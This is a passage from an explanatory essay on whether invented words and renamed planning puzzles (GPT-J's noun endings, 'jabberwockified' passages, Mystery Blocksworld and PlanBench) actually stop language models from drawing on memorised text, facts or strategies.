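If "cormasiveness" came out as more probable than "cormasivity", they counted "-ness" as GPT-J's choice.

To represent the two explanations, the researchers used two much simpler programs and fitted both to adjectives and nouns from GPT-J's training data. The rule-based program derives rules such as "after *-tive*, add *-ity*", rates the reliability of each, and applies the most reliable one that fits. The analogy-based program instead stores the examples, compares a new adjective with all of them, and chooses the ending whose examples are more similar to it in total. Because closer matches weigh more, a few very similar words can outweigh many less similar ones. Each program had one version that counted each distinct word once and another that counted every occurrence.

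The table shows how often each version made the same choice as GPT-J:

| Invented adjective | Rules, each word once | Rules, every occurrence | Analogy, each word once | Analogy, every occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tegornable | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| friquish | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| cormasive | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| momogorous | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

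(Each row gives one example but covers all 50 adjectives with that ending.)

The first two rows don't help us choose between the explanations, because both programs always chose "-ity" after "-able" and "-ness" after "-ish". Adjectives in "-ive" and "-ous" are more useful, since real ones take both endings. For these, the analogy program that counts every occurrence matched GPT-J most closely. Its lead is statistically significant for "-ous", but for "-ive" it is not significantly ahead of the rule program that also counts every occurrence.

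The programs differ on the invented adjective "pepulative". The rule program added "-ity", because that is the most reliable ending after "-tive". Among nouns formed from adjectives in "-lative", "-ity" also outnumbers "-ness", by 88 to 27. But "pepulative" is particularly similar to "manipulative", and the training data contain "manipulativeness" 1,544 times and "manipulativity" only 26 times. The analogy program that counts every occurrence therefore added "-ness", and so did GPT-J.

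Hofmann and colleagues also tested real words. They argue that if GPT-J formed regular nouns by rule, it would not have to store them and should be equally confident about common and rare ones. They compared nouns that occur more than 100 times in the data with those that occur at most ten times. GPT-J was more confident about the common nouns for all ten adjective endings tested and with every prompt. The difference was larger for endings where "-ity" and "-ness" compete more.

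The researchers conclude that their findings refute the idea that GPT-J uses rules here, which seems too strong. The frequency effect is good evidence that GPT-J stores nouns it has seen, but a model could store those nouns and still have a rule for new adjectives. For the new adjectives, the best program matched only about 70% of GPT-J's choices in the two informative classes, where random guessing would match half. A different rule-based program might do better. The comparison does show that analogy explains these choices at least as well as the rules the researchers tried, and clearly better for "-ous".

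The correct noun, "friquishness", was not in GPT-J's training data, but the model could have arrived at it through its likeness to "selfishness" and other stored words. This is a problem for the first premise. The same process can also produce errors. With one prompt, GPT-J preferred "turgeishity" and "prienishity", although no noun in the data used for the comparison ends in "-ishity". Hofmann and colleagues (2024) suggest in their preprint that irrelevant earlier parts of the word influenced the choice.

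GPT-4 is newer and larger than GPT-J, but it matched human judgement less often. When 22 native speakers chose between the nouns, GPT-4 agreed with the majority on 44% of the "-ive" adjectives and 40% of the "-ous" adjectives, compared with 63% and 50% for GPT-J. The analogy program that counts each word once did best, at 76% and 64%. Hofmann and colleagues infer that people generalise from the words they know, whereas these models give extra weight to words that appear often in their training data.

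### Words without spelling

A tester can reduce the leak by rejecting invented words that are too close to real ones, or by using random strings, but the words are still made of tokens. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Do PLMs Know and Understand Ontological Knowledge?*, avoided this by inventing words without letters. They worked with BERT and RoBERTa, older models that fill in blanks in a text. Both models have a special token that marks a blank. Almost any word can fill a blank, so the token's embedding should not favour a particular meaning.

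Wu and colleagues picked random points at a fixed distance *d* from the embedding of that token and fed them to the model as if they were words. They set

*d* = α · min‖**z**ₜ − **z**_blank‖, with 0 < α < 1,

where **z** stands for an embedding and the minimum runs over all the other tokens in the vocabulary. This puts each new word closer to the blank than any real token is. The new words also had to be at least *d* apart, so that the model could distinguish them.

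The model then had to complete arguments such as "*X* is a person. Person is an animal. Therefore, *X* is a particular …", with one of these points in place of *X*. When the researchers left out both premises, the correct answer usually ranked low, as expected if the word has almost no meaning. They still checked whether the models favoured particular answers about the new words, since even a point near the blank has a particular position. Adding premises improved the ranking, but Wu and colleagues point out that one premise contained the answer. The model may simply have favoured a word it had just read, and removing the invented word's spelling does not prevent that.

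The method requires direct access to a model's embeddings. Testers have this for models whose weights they can download, but not for a commercial model that accepts only text. For ChatGPT, Wu and colleagues had to use the letters "X" and "Y", reasoning that single letters convey no meaning. But these letters are not new to a model, since they appear in many algebra and logic exercises.

### Which leaks could change an answer

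The ending of "wumpus" suggests a singular noun and perhaps an animal with a Latin name. It doesn't show whether Max is bright, because the invented words are the same whether the question contains "No jompus is bright" or "Every jompus is bright".

More generally, let *F* be everything the form of the words suggests and *A* the correct answer. If the tester draws the words at random, independently of the rest of the question, then

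P(*A* | *F*) = P(*A*).

Knowing what the words suggest doesn't change the probability of each answer. A word's form may still cause or prevent an individual error, but it can't give a model a systematic advantage. For instance, Sadhu and colleagues' generator produced the name "Atool", which looks like "a tool". The resemblance would help a model judge whether things are man-made only if such names went to man-made things more often than to others.

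A tester who chose the words by ear could easily call the gentle creatures "loomas" and the dangerous ones "krags", and the sounds could then hint at the answer. Assigning the words at random would solve this problem, but it would not help where part of a word has a meaning of its own. If every wumpus is "glorpless", a model can tell from the ending that wumpuses have no glorp. Random assignment also would not help with "friquish", because that question is about the form of the word.

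A tester who suspects that the form of the invented words gives away the answer can swap the words and ask again. Swapping "wumpus" and "jompus" throughout the question about Max doesn't change the correct answer. If a model's answers change more often after the swap than when the original question is repeated, the model is responding to the form of the words.

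## Recovering a text's meaning from the words left unchanged

Even when the invented words in a question provide no clues to its meaning, the English words around them can. Andrew Ingraham (1903), in *Swain School Lectures*, illustrated this with the sentence "The gostak distims the doshes." Nobody knows what it means, but a reader who assumes it is English can infer that there are several doshes and that distimming is something a gostak does to them. Ingraham then supposed that the doshes are galloons and concluded that the gostak distims some galloons.

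That conclusion holds whatever the words mean. If the gostak is a cook who peels the potatoes, and potatoes are vegetables, then the cook peels some vegetables. Testers write nonsense-word questions to elicit inferences of this kind. Ingraham had a low opinion of such inferences. He thought people often go from sentence to sentence in this way, using words as "substitutes for thoughts".

A reader could also try to guess what a gostak is. One sentence is too little to go on, since the gostak could equally be a committee that rejects the proposals, but some language models can guess surprisingly well from a whole paragraph. This is a problem for the second premise, that no stored text, fact or solution helps with the question, because a model that works out which real words were replaced can use whatever it knows about them.

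### What survives the replacement

*The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) presents examples of language models recovering a text's meaning from the words left unchanged, and *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language* (Lupyan and Yang, 2026) measures how often they succeed. In Lupyan and Yang's procedure, a program splits each content word (mainly nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) into a stem and an ending, replaces the stem with a randomly chosen invented word from the ARC Nonword Database, and puts the ending back. "A boy walked into a store to buy some gum" becomes "A throse clirsed into a ghoathe to glarn some scrill". The invented words closely resemble few English words, and the program pairs them with real words at random, so their form carries no information about the original.

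The program leaves function words (articles, pronouns, prepositions and most auxiliary verbs) unchanged. It also keeps word order, punctuation, capital letters and numbers written in digits. Repeated stems are still recognisable as repeats, because the program gives a stem the same replacement throughout a passage.

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas tried the method on an ESPN report about an American football player on the day it appeared, too late for any model to have seen it in training. These are some of the phrases, with the translations by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro:

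| Original | With invented words | Gemini's translation |
|---|---|---|
| 88 receptions for 884 yards with the Dolphins | 88 plonges for 884 spelchs with the Phlal | 88 receptions for 884 yards with the Eagles |
| a one-year extension for $12 million | a stauce-weash thilm for $12 proose | a one-year deal for $12 million |
| relative mediocrity | plulk scrowth | steady growth |
| was underpaid on his old contract | was phrisped on his scybe thwique | was put on waivers |

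The numbers 88 and 884 suggest American football. Reports on the sport often give a player's catches followed by the yards gained, and 884 yards from 88 catches is an ordinary average of about ten yards each. Once the model has identified the sport, the capitalised "Phlal" is probably a team and "$12 proose" probably a salary. The stem "skerb" replaces "come" both where the player is "coming off" a good year and where earlier years "came before it", which narrows the choice further because a translation has to fit both places.

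Gemini chose the wrong team and replaced "mediocrity" with "growth". But it could still have used its knowledge of football to correctly answer a test question about which sport the passage described, even though the disguise had removed every word that names anything in the game.

Restoring a single real word can help a model recover much more of a text's meaning. In another example, someone on Reddit asks whether *ontbijtspek*, a Dutch breakfast bacon, is safe to eat raw. When OpenAI's o3 translated the disguised post, it wrote a question about whether the flavour enhancer MSG is safe to eat in the United States. After the researchers restored "the Netherlands", which the program had turned into "the Splud", o3 wrote about smoked beef from a Dutch supermarket, and almost everything else in the translation matched the original.

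Context helps even when it consists largely of invented words. On its own, "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" could mean almost anything, but earlier in the same passage a woman "ghunged up a staught zawk, and thwuiffed down". The unchanged words "up" and "down" suggest that she pulled up a chair and sat down. Given the whole passage, which came from an unpublished text, models translated the sentence as "He dragged a spare chair", while the original was "He dragged a second chair".

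### How much models recover

Examples like these could be lucky or well chosen, so Lupyan and Yang tested 150 passages, 50 each from podcast transcripts, film and television scripts, and fiction. They told GPT-5.1 that nonsense words had replaced the English ones and asked it to translate the passages. They also told it to ignore any resemblance to real words and avoid vague fillers like "something".

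To score the translations, they used an OpenAI program that gives a whole text a single embedding, which reflects what the text is about. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings, **a** and **b**, is

sim(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖),

which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The mean similarity between translation and original was 0.59, and individual passages ranged from 0.34 to 0.99. Since a bland translation might resemble any podcast or any novel, Lupyan and Yang also compared each translation with a randomly chosen original from the same genre. That baseline was 0.43. The gap of 0.16 is far too large to be chance, and it shows that the model recovered something specific to each passage and not just the genre.

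It is harder to say how much of the meaning the model recovers. A score of 0.59 doesn't mean that it recovered 59%, especially as unrelated passages already score 0.43. Lupyan and Yang find that the measure works as expected below 0.3 and above 0.7. Between those values, where the mean falls, a translation with the right gist but few correct details scores about the same as one with the wrong gist and some correct details, although the second kind is rarer. One translation with a listed similarity of 0.64 turns an old mare grazing in a hillside pasture into a young person playing near a path.

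The researchers also asked the model what each invented word meant. Common verbs like "think" and "know" were among the easiest to identify, and nouns were among the hardest. This matters for nonsense-word questions because they mostly replace nouns.

Lupyan and Yang removed various cues to see which ones the model needed. Scores fell when they removed auxiliary verbs (alone or together with prepositions), when they removed capital letters and numerals, and when they simplified the punctuation. Average scores did not fall when they replaced every content word with "BLANK" (keeping its ending), even though this hid which gaps had held the same word. Some passages became unrecoverable, while the model recovered others much better. Repetition seems to help with individual words, since those that occurred more often in a passage were easier to translate, but the model could evidently do without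 it.

One example from Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas is a passage about American law that begins "In the BLANK BLANK, BLANK BLANK has BLANK over any BLANK BLANK's BLANK". Gemini 3 Pro translated this as "In the United States, federal law has precedence over any state government's authority". The original went on to describe a Massachusetts law about labels on hearing aids, but Gemini's version described a Massachusetts law on cigarette packages. The passage came from the supplement to a published paper, so it may have been in the training data. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas note that no model they tested restored the hearing aids, which suggests that the models rebuilt the passage instead of retrieving it.

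The surviving words don't indicate a particular state, so they can't explain how the model arrived at "Massachusetts". It may have drawn on what it had learned about a 2001 Supreme Court case over tobacco advertising, which Massachusetts lost. A model can use memorised facts when it reconstructs a passage.

Lupyan and Yang found that base models, which have only learned to predict text, failed completely at recovering the meaning. Models further trained to follow instructions did badly unless they were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Gemini 3 Pro did best, followed by GPT-5.1. Newer models have since replaced both, so these results may understate what current models can do.

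Lupyan and Yang say they have only the vaguest idea how models recover a text's meaning from the words left unchanged. They don't know, for instance, whether a model first identifies the topic and then the words, or the other way round. A reasoning model might try out a meaning for one word, check it against the other places where the word occurs, and revise it.

People have this ability too, but to a much lesser degree. In an earlier experiment that Lupyan and Yang describe, adults read a children's story of about 600 words in which "stronk" stood for "cricket". Afterwards, 38% of them correctly chose "an insect" as its meaning from a list, compared with none of the people who had not read the story.

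### Famous texts and unpublished ones

The passage that scored 0.99 was from Charles Dickens's *Great Expectations*. Its disguised version included "My skelt's swoaf frurg being Strizz, and my Whulge frurg Phelve". The model translated this as "My father's family name being Pirrip, and my Christian name Philip", which is exactly what Dickens wrote. A reader might work out "name" from the grammar, but not "Pirrip". *OWL* (2025), a study of what models remember from books, hides a character's name in a passage and treats a correct guess as a likely sign of memorisation, because names are hard to predict. By that standard, the model had recognised the novel and was remembering it.

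Recognising the passage was still impressive. Lupyan and Yang argue that a "stochastic parrot", a program that only strings likely words together, could not do this even if the book was in its training data, because almost every content word was gone. They may be right, but a tester who disguised the passage this way to prevent recall would have failed.

Training on a text did not guarantee that the model could recover it. Lupyan and Yang compared nine pairs of passages matched by topic. One passage in each pair came from a source known to be in the training data, such as Wikipedia, and the other from an unpublished student essay. The mean similarity was 0.69 for the published passages and 0.61 for the essays. The difference was not statistically significant, but nine pairs are too few to rule out a real advantage of this size. The essay results show that a model can recover much of a text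 it has never seen. One essay scored 0.92, while a Wikipedia excerpt on the same topic scored 0.54.

That essay was about a film, and one sentence introduced a character named Chow Mo-wan, disguised as "Wourge Phrear-gwurr". The model translated this as "we meet a man, Chow". The essay was not in the training data, but other descriptions of the film presumably were, and it is hard to see where else the name could have come from. Using an unpublished essay ruled out recall of its text, but the model could still draw on remembered facts about the film.

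### Disguising a question so that nobody can trace it

A disguised question can fail in the same way as the Dickens passage. Suppose a tester turns "I speak without a mouth and hear without ears" into "I frurg without a skelt and plim without swoafs". A model might still recognise the riddle from the pattern "I … without a … and … without …" and answer "an echo". Similarly, a model may recognise a maths problem from its unchanged numbers, or a planning puzzle from its structure.

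A tester can check whether the model can recover the original question by asking it to translate the disguised version back into English. The tester should compare the translation with the original and, as Lupyan and Yang did, with other questions of the same type, since all riddles are somewhat alike. If the model restores the original, the disguise has failed. Otherwise the disguise may have worked, though the model could still have recognised the kind of problem without recovering its wording.

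Changing the numbers removes one cue and does little harm to the question, provided that the tester also updates the answer. Removing prepositions would also make the meaning harder to recover, but it would often remove information needed to answer the question, since different conclusions follow from "the wumpus is in the jompus" and "the wumpus is under the jompus".

The question about Max has no original to recover. "Every wumpus is a jompus" could stand for "Every cat is a mammal", "Every square is a rectangle" or thousands of other sentences, and the real adjective in "No jompus is bright" hardly narrows the choice. A model can't recall what wumpuses are, though it may still recall how to do such exercises. The second premise is therefore much more likely to hold for short abstract questions than for disguised passages.

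### Likely meanings and valid conclusions

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas conclude that pattern matching is "a key ingredient" of real intelligence, not an alternative to it. They compare the translations to how people use the surrounding words to read a blurred one. They also argue that human reasoning depends on content more than people usually assume. For example, adults who can correctly define an even number still sometimes call 798 odd.

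A follow-up study further supports this argument. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) asked 142 people and 46 language models about everyday events. People chose the right answer 71% of the time on average. When told that the soup was on the stove and Ali turned on the stove, they correctly said the soup would get warmer. When told that the soup was on the table instead, they often failed to say it would get colder. Many models made similar mistakes.

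But nobody could answer the question about the soup if "soup", "stove" and "table" were invented words and the rest of the text gave no clue to their meaning. Studdiford and Lupyan distinguish their scenarios from tasks that can be solved with abstract logic. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas accept that people can reason with rigorous logic, and suggest that they do so with the help of tools such as mathematical notation, diagrams and language itself. Even if their account of everyday thought is right, it leaves open whether a model can make the deduction about Max.

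The artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio replied to their paper in *Unreasonable Effectiveness*, an essay published in Cybernetic Forests the same month. He finds the translations remarkable but sees no need to attribute them to thought. On his account, a person writes a prompt that supplies a structure, and the model fills it with likely words, which he calls "a process of probabilities, not reason". This contrast is too simple, because a model might give a conclusion a high probability because it has applied a rule. Still, finding a likely meaning is different from drawing a valid conclusion.

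Let *C* be the surviving cues and *M* a way of assigning meanings to the invented words. Translation looks for the most probable assignment,

*M*\* = argmax P(*M* | *C*).

A deduction is valid if its conclusion is true under every *M* that makes the premises true. Gemini's "Eagles" was a sensible guess but wrong. Ingraham's conclusion about the galloons must be true if his premises are, and he reached it without choosing an *M*. A model's success or failure at translation therefore doesn't show whether it can deduce.

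A tester could ask a question whose correct answer differs from the likely one, as Zimmerman and colleagues did with their fictional languages. In one disguised version of the passage on American law, federal law is "sprarb phlaint" and state law is "strith phlaint", and when the two conflict, "the strith phlaint is whoaped", meaning that the state law is invalid. A tester could change this to "the sprarb phlaint is whoaped", leave the rest unchanged, and ask which phlaint is whoaped. A model that relies on its memory of American law will answer "strith", while one that follows the text will answer "sprarb".

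## Recognising a known puzzle under new names

A model can benefit from memory without working out what any invented word stands for. A chess player who reads the rules of chess with every term replaced by nonsense will soon recognise the game, because one kind of piece moves in an L shape and jumps over others, and a player loses when a certain piece cannot escape capture. The reader can then use what they know about openings and endgames. If a language model can do the same, the second premise fails for the problem as a whole, even though every term in it is new.

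Planning puzzles are a good way to test this. A tester can state all the rules, so a solver doesn't need to know what the names mean, and a program can check every answer.

### Blocksworld in three vocabularies

Blocksworld is a puzzle about blocks on a table and a hand that can hold one block at a time. A block is "clear" if it has nothing on top of it and is not in the hand. There are four moves:

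- pick up a block from the table, if the block is clear and the hand is empty
- put down the block in the hand on the table
- stack the block in the hand on another block, if that block is clear
- unstack a block from another block, if the upper block is clear and the hand is empty

Suppose that block B is on top of block C, that A and C are on the table, and that the goal is to have C on top of B. The hand has to move B out of the way first, so the shortest plan has four moves. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, gave a model a four-block version of this puzzle in three vocabularies. Here is the plan in each:

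| Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| unstack B from C | feast B from C | wio5amhq7814n006 B C |
| put down B | succumb B | kip9uw781pv62umn B |
| pick up C | attack C | u64y1a9apusmslxb C |
| stack C on B | overcome C from B | j4gv801gnu2it0yj C B |

Mystery Blocksworld gives ordinary words new meanings. "Province" means that a block is clear, "planet" that it is on the table, "harmony" that the hand is empty, "pain" that the hand is holding the block, and "craves" that one block is on top of another. One of the rules the solver has to plan from is that attacking an object requires province, planet and harmony, and results in pain. In the third version, random strings of letters and digits replace these words.

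The new names leave the solutions unchanged. Let *s* be the set of facts that are true at some point in the puzzle. Each move *a* requires certain facts, pre(*a*), makes others true, add(*a*), and makes others false, del(*a*). The move is legal if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and it leads to

*s*′ = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*).

A renaming *r* gives every fact and every move its own new name, in both the rules and the puzzle. If move *a* is legal in state *s* and leads to state *s*′, then *r*(*a*) is legal in *r*(*s*) and leads to *r*(*s*′), and any move that was illegal stays illegal. The renamed puzzle therefore has the same solutions as the original, with the moves renamed. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program that ignores what names mean, solved all 600 test puzzles in each of the three vocabularies, in a fraction of a second each.

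### From PlanBench to the first reasoning models

The puzzles come from *PlanBench*, a benchmark that Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) introduced in response to claims that language models could plan. Most of these claims rested on everyday tasks, where it is hard to tell whether a model is planning or retrieving something it knows. PlanBench instead uses puzzles from planning research, mainly Blocksworld and a delivery puzzle called Logistics, and includes versions that replace the original names with misleading words or random strings. The published benchmark includes about 26,250 prompts and the tools for producing more.

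Two years later, the main test set of 600 Blocksworld puzzles was still hard for language models, although it used only three to five blocks and plans of 2 to 16 moves. Llama 3.1 405B solved the most puzzles with the ordinary names, 62.6%, but only five of the 600 in Mystery Blocksworld. When the prompt included one solved example, the best score on Mystery Blocksworld was GPT-4's 4.3%.

OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, did much better. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) reported that it solved 97.8% of the puzzles with the ordinary names, 52.8% in Mystery Blocksworld and 37.3% with random strings. A smaller model, o1-mini, scored 56.6%, 19.1% and 3.5% on the same three versions. On Logistics, o1-preview fell from 94% to 52% when random strings replaced the names. All of these models are long out of date.

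Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that the older models had been retrieving their answers approximately, not planning. One of their own results complicates this reverse inference. They gave GPT-4 the Mystery puzzles with a complete key, which explained, for instance, that "harmony" means an empty hand. GPT-4 solved 10% of these, compared with about 35% of the puzzles with ordinary names. If its only problem had been failing to recognise Blocksworld, the key should have brought the two figures close together. GPT-4 evidently had trouble translating, planning and translating back within one answer, regardless of what it remembered about Blocksworld.

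### Eight puzzles and 360 new tasks

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, and a 2026 revision added newer models. They used eight domains (kinds of puzzle with fixed rules) from the 2023 International Planning Competition. In Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes to marked places on a grid. In Childsnack, the task is to make and serve sandwiches to children, some of whom have allergies. Another domain, Blocksworld, has up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 moves.

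Corrêa and colleagues generated 45 new tasks in each domain, 360 in total, so that no model could have seen them in training. Each prompt contained the formal rules, the task, a solved example from each of two other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools. A validator program then checked each plan move by move and rejected it if any move was illegal or the plan did not reach the goal. For the second half of the experiment, they replaced the name of every action, fact type and object with a random string.

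| Model | Solved with original names | Solved with random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |

GPT-3.5 solved nothing in either version. The best conventional planner, with 30 minutes per task, solved 234 in both.

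Every model that could solve any tasks solved fewer when the names changed, so the original names had helped. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only slightly fewer, and it solved almost as many renamed tasks as the best planner. It can't have remembered the plans, because the tasks were new and the names random. But its written reasoning was much longer on the renamed tasks and sometimes reached the limit of 65,536 tokens.

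Newer models don't all do well on renamed puzzles. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) tested several on 600 PlanBench puzzles of the Mystery type. Claude 4.6 solved 60.5% and GPT-5.2 only 6.2%. GPT-5.2's score is surprising, since the older GPT-5 solved 152 of Corrêa and colleagues' renamed tasks, which are far larger. Different reasoning settings might explain it, because a model that has to answer immediately has little chance on puzzles like these.

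### Which puzzles Gemini recognised

Gemini models show their written reasoning, so Corrêa and colleagues could look for signs that Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the puzzles. For example, when given rules made entirely of random strings, it worked out that they described an agent pushing things around a grid and identified the puzzle as Sokoban. The model recognised the puzzle consistently in four of the eight domains and never in the other four.

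| Domain | Identified under random strings? | Solved with original names | Solved with random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | yes | 34 | 31 |
| Floortile | yes | 25 | 18 |
| Sokoban | yes | 15 | 14 |
| Transport | yes | 30 | 34 |
| Childsnack | no | 44 | 40 |
| Miconic | no | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | no | 16 | 15 |
| Spanner | no | 45 | 44 |

In Floortile, robots paint a floor in a pattern. Transport is a puzzle about deliveries, Miconic about an elevator and its passengers, Rovers about vehicles on another planet, and Spanner about collecting tools to tighten nuts.

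With the random strings, the number of tasks Gemini solved fell from 104 to 97 in the four domains it identified and from 141 to 134 in the other four, a net loss of seven in each group. If it had coped mainly by recognising the puzzles, it should have lost more where it did not recognise them. Corrêa and colleagues therefore argue that its ability is not reducible to recalling the domain, and the 134 tasks it solved in domains it never identified support this.

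However, the equal losses do not show that recognition is useless. Net figures hide changes in both directions. The Transport score rose by four tasks, although renaming cannot make a puzzle logically easier, so at least part of the change may be chance. If *g* tasks changed from unsolved to solved and *l* from solved to unsolved, the standard error of the net change is roughly √(*g* + *l*). At least 15 tasks must have changed in the first group and seven in the second, so the standard error of the difference between the two losses is at least √22, or about 4.7 tasks. Recognition could have reduced or increased Gemini's losses by several tasks without showing up in these totals.

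The two groups also contain different puzzles. Gemini found Spanner easy under either set of names but solved only a third of the Sokoban tasks. A fair test of recognition would compare tasks the model identified with tasks it did not identify from the same domain, but Gemini's identifications were too consistent within each domain to allow this.

A model may also use a remembered method without naming the puzzle it comes from. Someone can solve an elevator puzzle by treating it as collecting things and dropping them off, without thinking of the name "Miconic". Written reasoning can show that a model has identified a puzzle, but the lack of any mention is weaker evidence that the model didn't draw on something familiar.

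Where Gemini did recognise a puzzle, it could not have remembered the plan for a new task, but it could have remembered a strategy. Corrêa and colleagues found that in Blocksworld the model often used the well-known strategy of putting every block on the table, then building the required towers from the bottom up. The four-move plan for blocks B and C follows this strategy. The strategy always works and never needs more than four moves per block, two to get the block onto the table and two to put it in its final place. A solver that remembers it only has to keep track of where the blocks are, rather than search for a plan, though this is still hard with 477 blocks.

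The other models' results suggest that recognition may have mattered more than Gemini 3.1 Pro's totals indicate. The next table gives each model's totals for the same two groups of domains.

| Model | Four domains Gemini 3.1 Pro identified | Other four domains |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 104 → 97 (−7%) | 141 → 134 (−5%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 105 → 91 (−13%) | 128 → 112 (−13%) |
| GPT-5 | 73 → 43 (−41%) | 132 → 109 (−17%) |
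| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63 → 56 (−11%) | 98 → 86 (−12%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 → 12 (−76%) | 107 → 81 (−24%) |

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 lost a much larger share of their solutions in the domains that Gemini 3.1 Pro could identify than in the others. Perhaps these puzzles are common in training data, and the original names had helped GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 use memorised information about them. Gemini still identified the puzzles without the names, and the other two models may not have. But three of the four puzzles involve positions on a grid or in a tower, so random strings may make them harder to keep track of. Both explanations remain possible because Corrêa and colleagues report on recognition only for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

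### Recognising a puzzle and using what one knows

A model that can work out what the new names mean can still fail to plan with them. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) replaced the names in Blocksworld with random English words. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 89% to 56%, and o4-mini's from 92% to 44%. They also made versions with words chosen to be especially difficult, and asked DeepSeek-R1 what each word stood for. It recovered most of the meanings, even in versions where it had usually failed to find a plan. When they rewrote a simple grid puzzle using the model's own translations, the model planned well again.

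So DeepSeek-R1 could have translated the puzzle into its familiar version first, but it often failed to benefit from this when asked only for a plan. For the second premise, this means a successful translation shows that the model could have drawn on memory, not that it did. It also suggests that a model can fail on a renamed puzzle even when it is able to recognise it.

Recognising a puzzle can even cause errors if it differs from the one the model remembers. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) asked models to apply the formal rules of 35 games and work out the position after a series of moves. One game, about farmers who trade goods, was missing two rules that common sense would supply. For example, when a player bought something, the old goods should have disappeared, but no rule removed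 them. Gemini 2.5 Pro could point out the missing rules when asked whether there were any mistakes, but when it had to play by the rules as written, it acted as though the missing ones were there, without saying so.

A tester could use this tendency to check whether a model follows the rules of a renamed puzzle or the rules of one it remembers. Suppose the table in Blocksworld has room for only two blocks. In the puzzle with A, B and C, the table is already full, so the familiar second move, putting B on the table, is illegal. The solver can put B on A instead, then pick up C and stack it on B. This plan also has four moves, but a solver that repeats the usual strategy will not find it.

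### Removing the names by degrees

Most experiments replace all the names at once, but Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, replaced them gradually. They gave Qwen 2.5-72B, a model from 2024, the same 40 Blocksworld puzzles five times, with meaningless strings replacing none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the names for facts and moves. A program checked each plan by executing it.

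| Share of names replaced | Valid plans |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 40.0% |

The model attempted a plan every time, but the number of malformed and illegal moves increased. The puzzles were the same at every level and renaming does not change the solutions, so differences in the logic cannot explain the fall. Debnath and colleagues attribute all of it to how easily the model can interpret the names.

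Blocksworld has only nine names for facts and moves. With half of them intact, a reader would probably still see words like "unstack" or "holding" and recognise the kind of puzzle. Yet the middle of the table shows that the model had already lost 20 of the 27.5 percentage points it lost in total. This suggests it had trouble working with the replacement strings even when the puzzle was recognisable. With 40 puzzles per level, though, the 95% interval around each score extends about 15 points in either direction, so the exact shape of the decline is uncertain.

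A second test by the same researchers did not show a decline. On separate sets of 40 puzzles, Qwen 2.5-72B solved 30% with the ordinary names and 35% with uninformative ones. The researchers leave this result as an open question. The first experiment is better evidence about renaming because it used the same puzzles throughout. But Qwen solved 67.5% of one sample of ordinary Blocksworld puzzles and 30% of another, so its score depends heavily on which puzzles the tester picks.

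### How a puzzle stops being new

Renaming a puzzle protects against recall only until someone publishes the renamed version. The wording of Mystery Blocksworld has been public since 2022, and Valmeekam and colleagues later printed the full key to it in an appendix. A model trained on their paper could have learned that "planet" means "on the table". Valmeekam and colleagues added the random strings in 2024 because they suspected that o1-preview might have seen the Mystery wording.

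The drop from 52.8% to 37.3% fits that suspicion, but they also changed the prompt format. A result from Świechowski and colleagues gives the suspicion a little more support. In their games, random strings were easier than reassigned words. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the position after five moves completely right in 73.4% of cases with the original names, 64.3% with random strings and 52.3% with unrelated dictionary words. o1-preview did better with reassigned words than with random strings, as one would expect if it had already seen the reassigned words. The models, tasks and strings all differed, so this is only weak evidence.

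Using new strings avoids published wording, but it doesn't create new puzzles. Three blocks can stand in 13 different arrangements, four in 73 and five in 501. With five blocks, there are 501² = 251,001 ways to choose a starting arrangement and a goal, but most of these differ from others only in the blocks' names. Five blocks can swap names in 120 ways, and counting renamed copies as one puzzle leaves only 2,111, plus 228 with four blocks and 29 with three. These figures include puzzles whose goal is already met and leave out those that specify only part of the goal, but they show how small the supply is. A developer could train a model on every puzzle of this size, and a tester could not then create an unseen one by changing the names.

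Researchers already train models on such puzzles. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that could not solve Blocksworld tasks at first. Its score rose to 29% after training on correct solutions, and to 50% with a method that also taught it to back out of dead ends.

Researchers can also generate the training material themselves. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026), an open model with 9 billion parameters, trained on generated plans, solved nearly all of the held-out puzzles. The Blocksworld puzzles had three to five blocks, so some of the test puzzles may have been training puzzles with the block names swapped, unless the researchers removed such matches.

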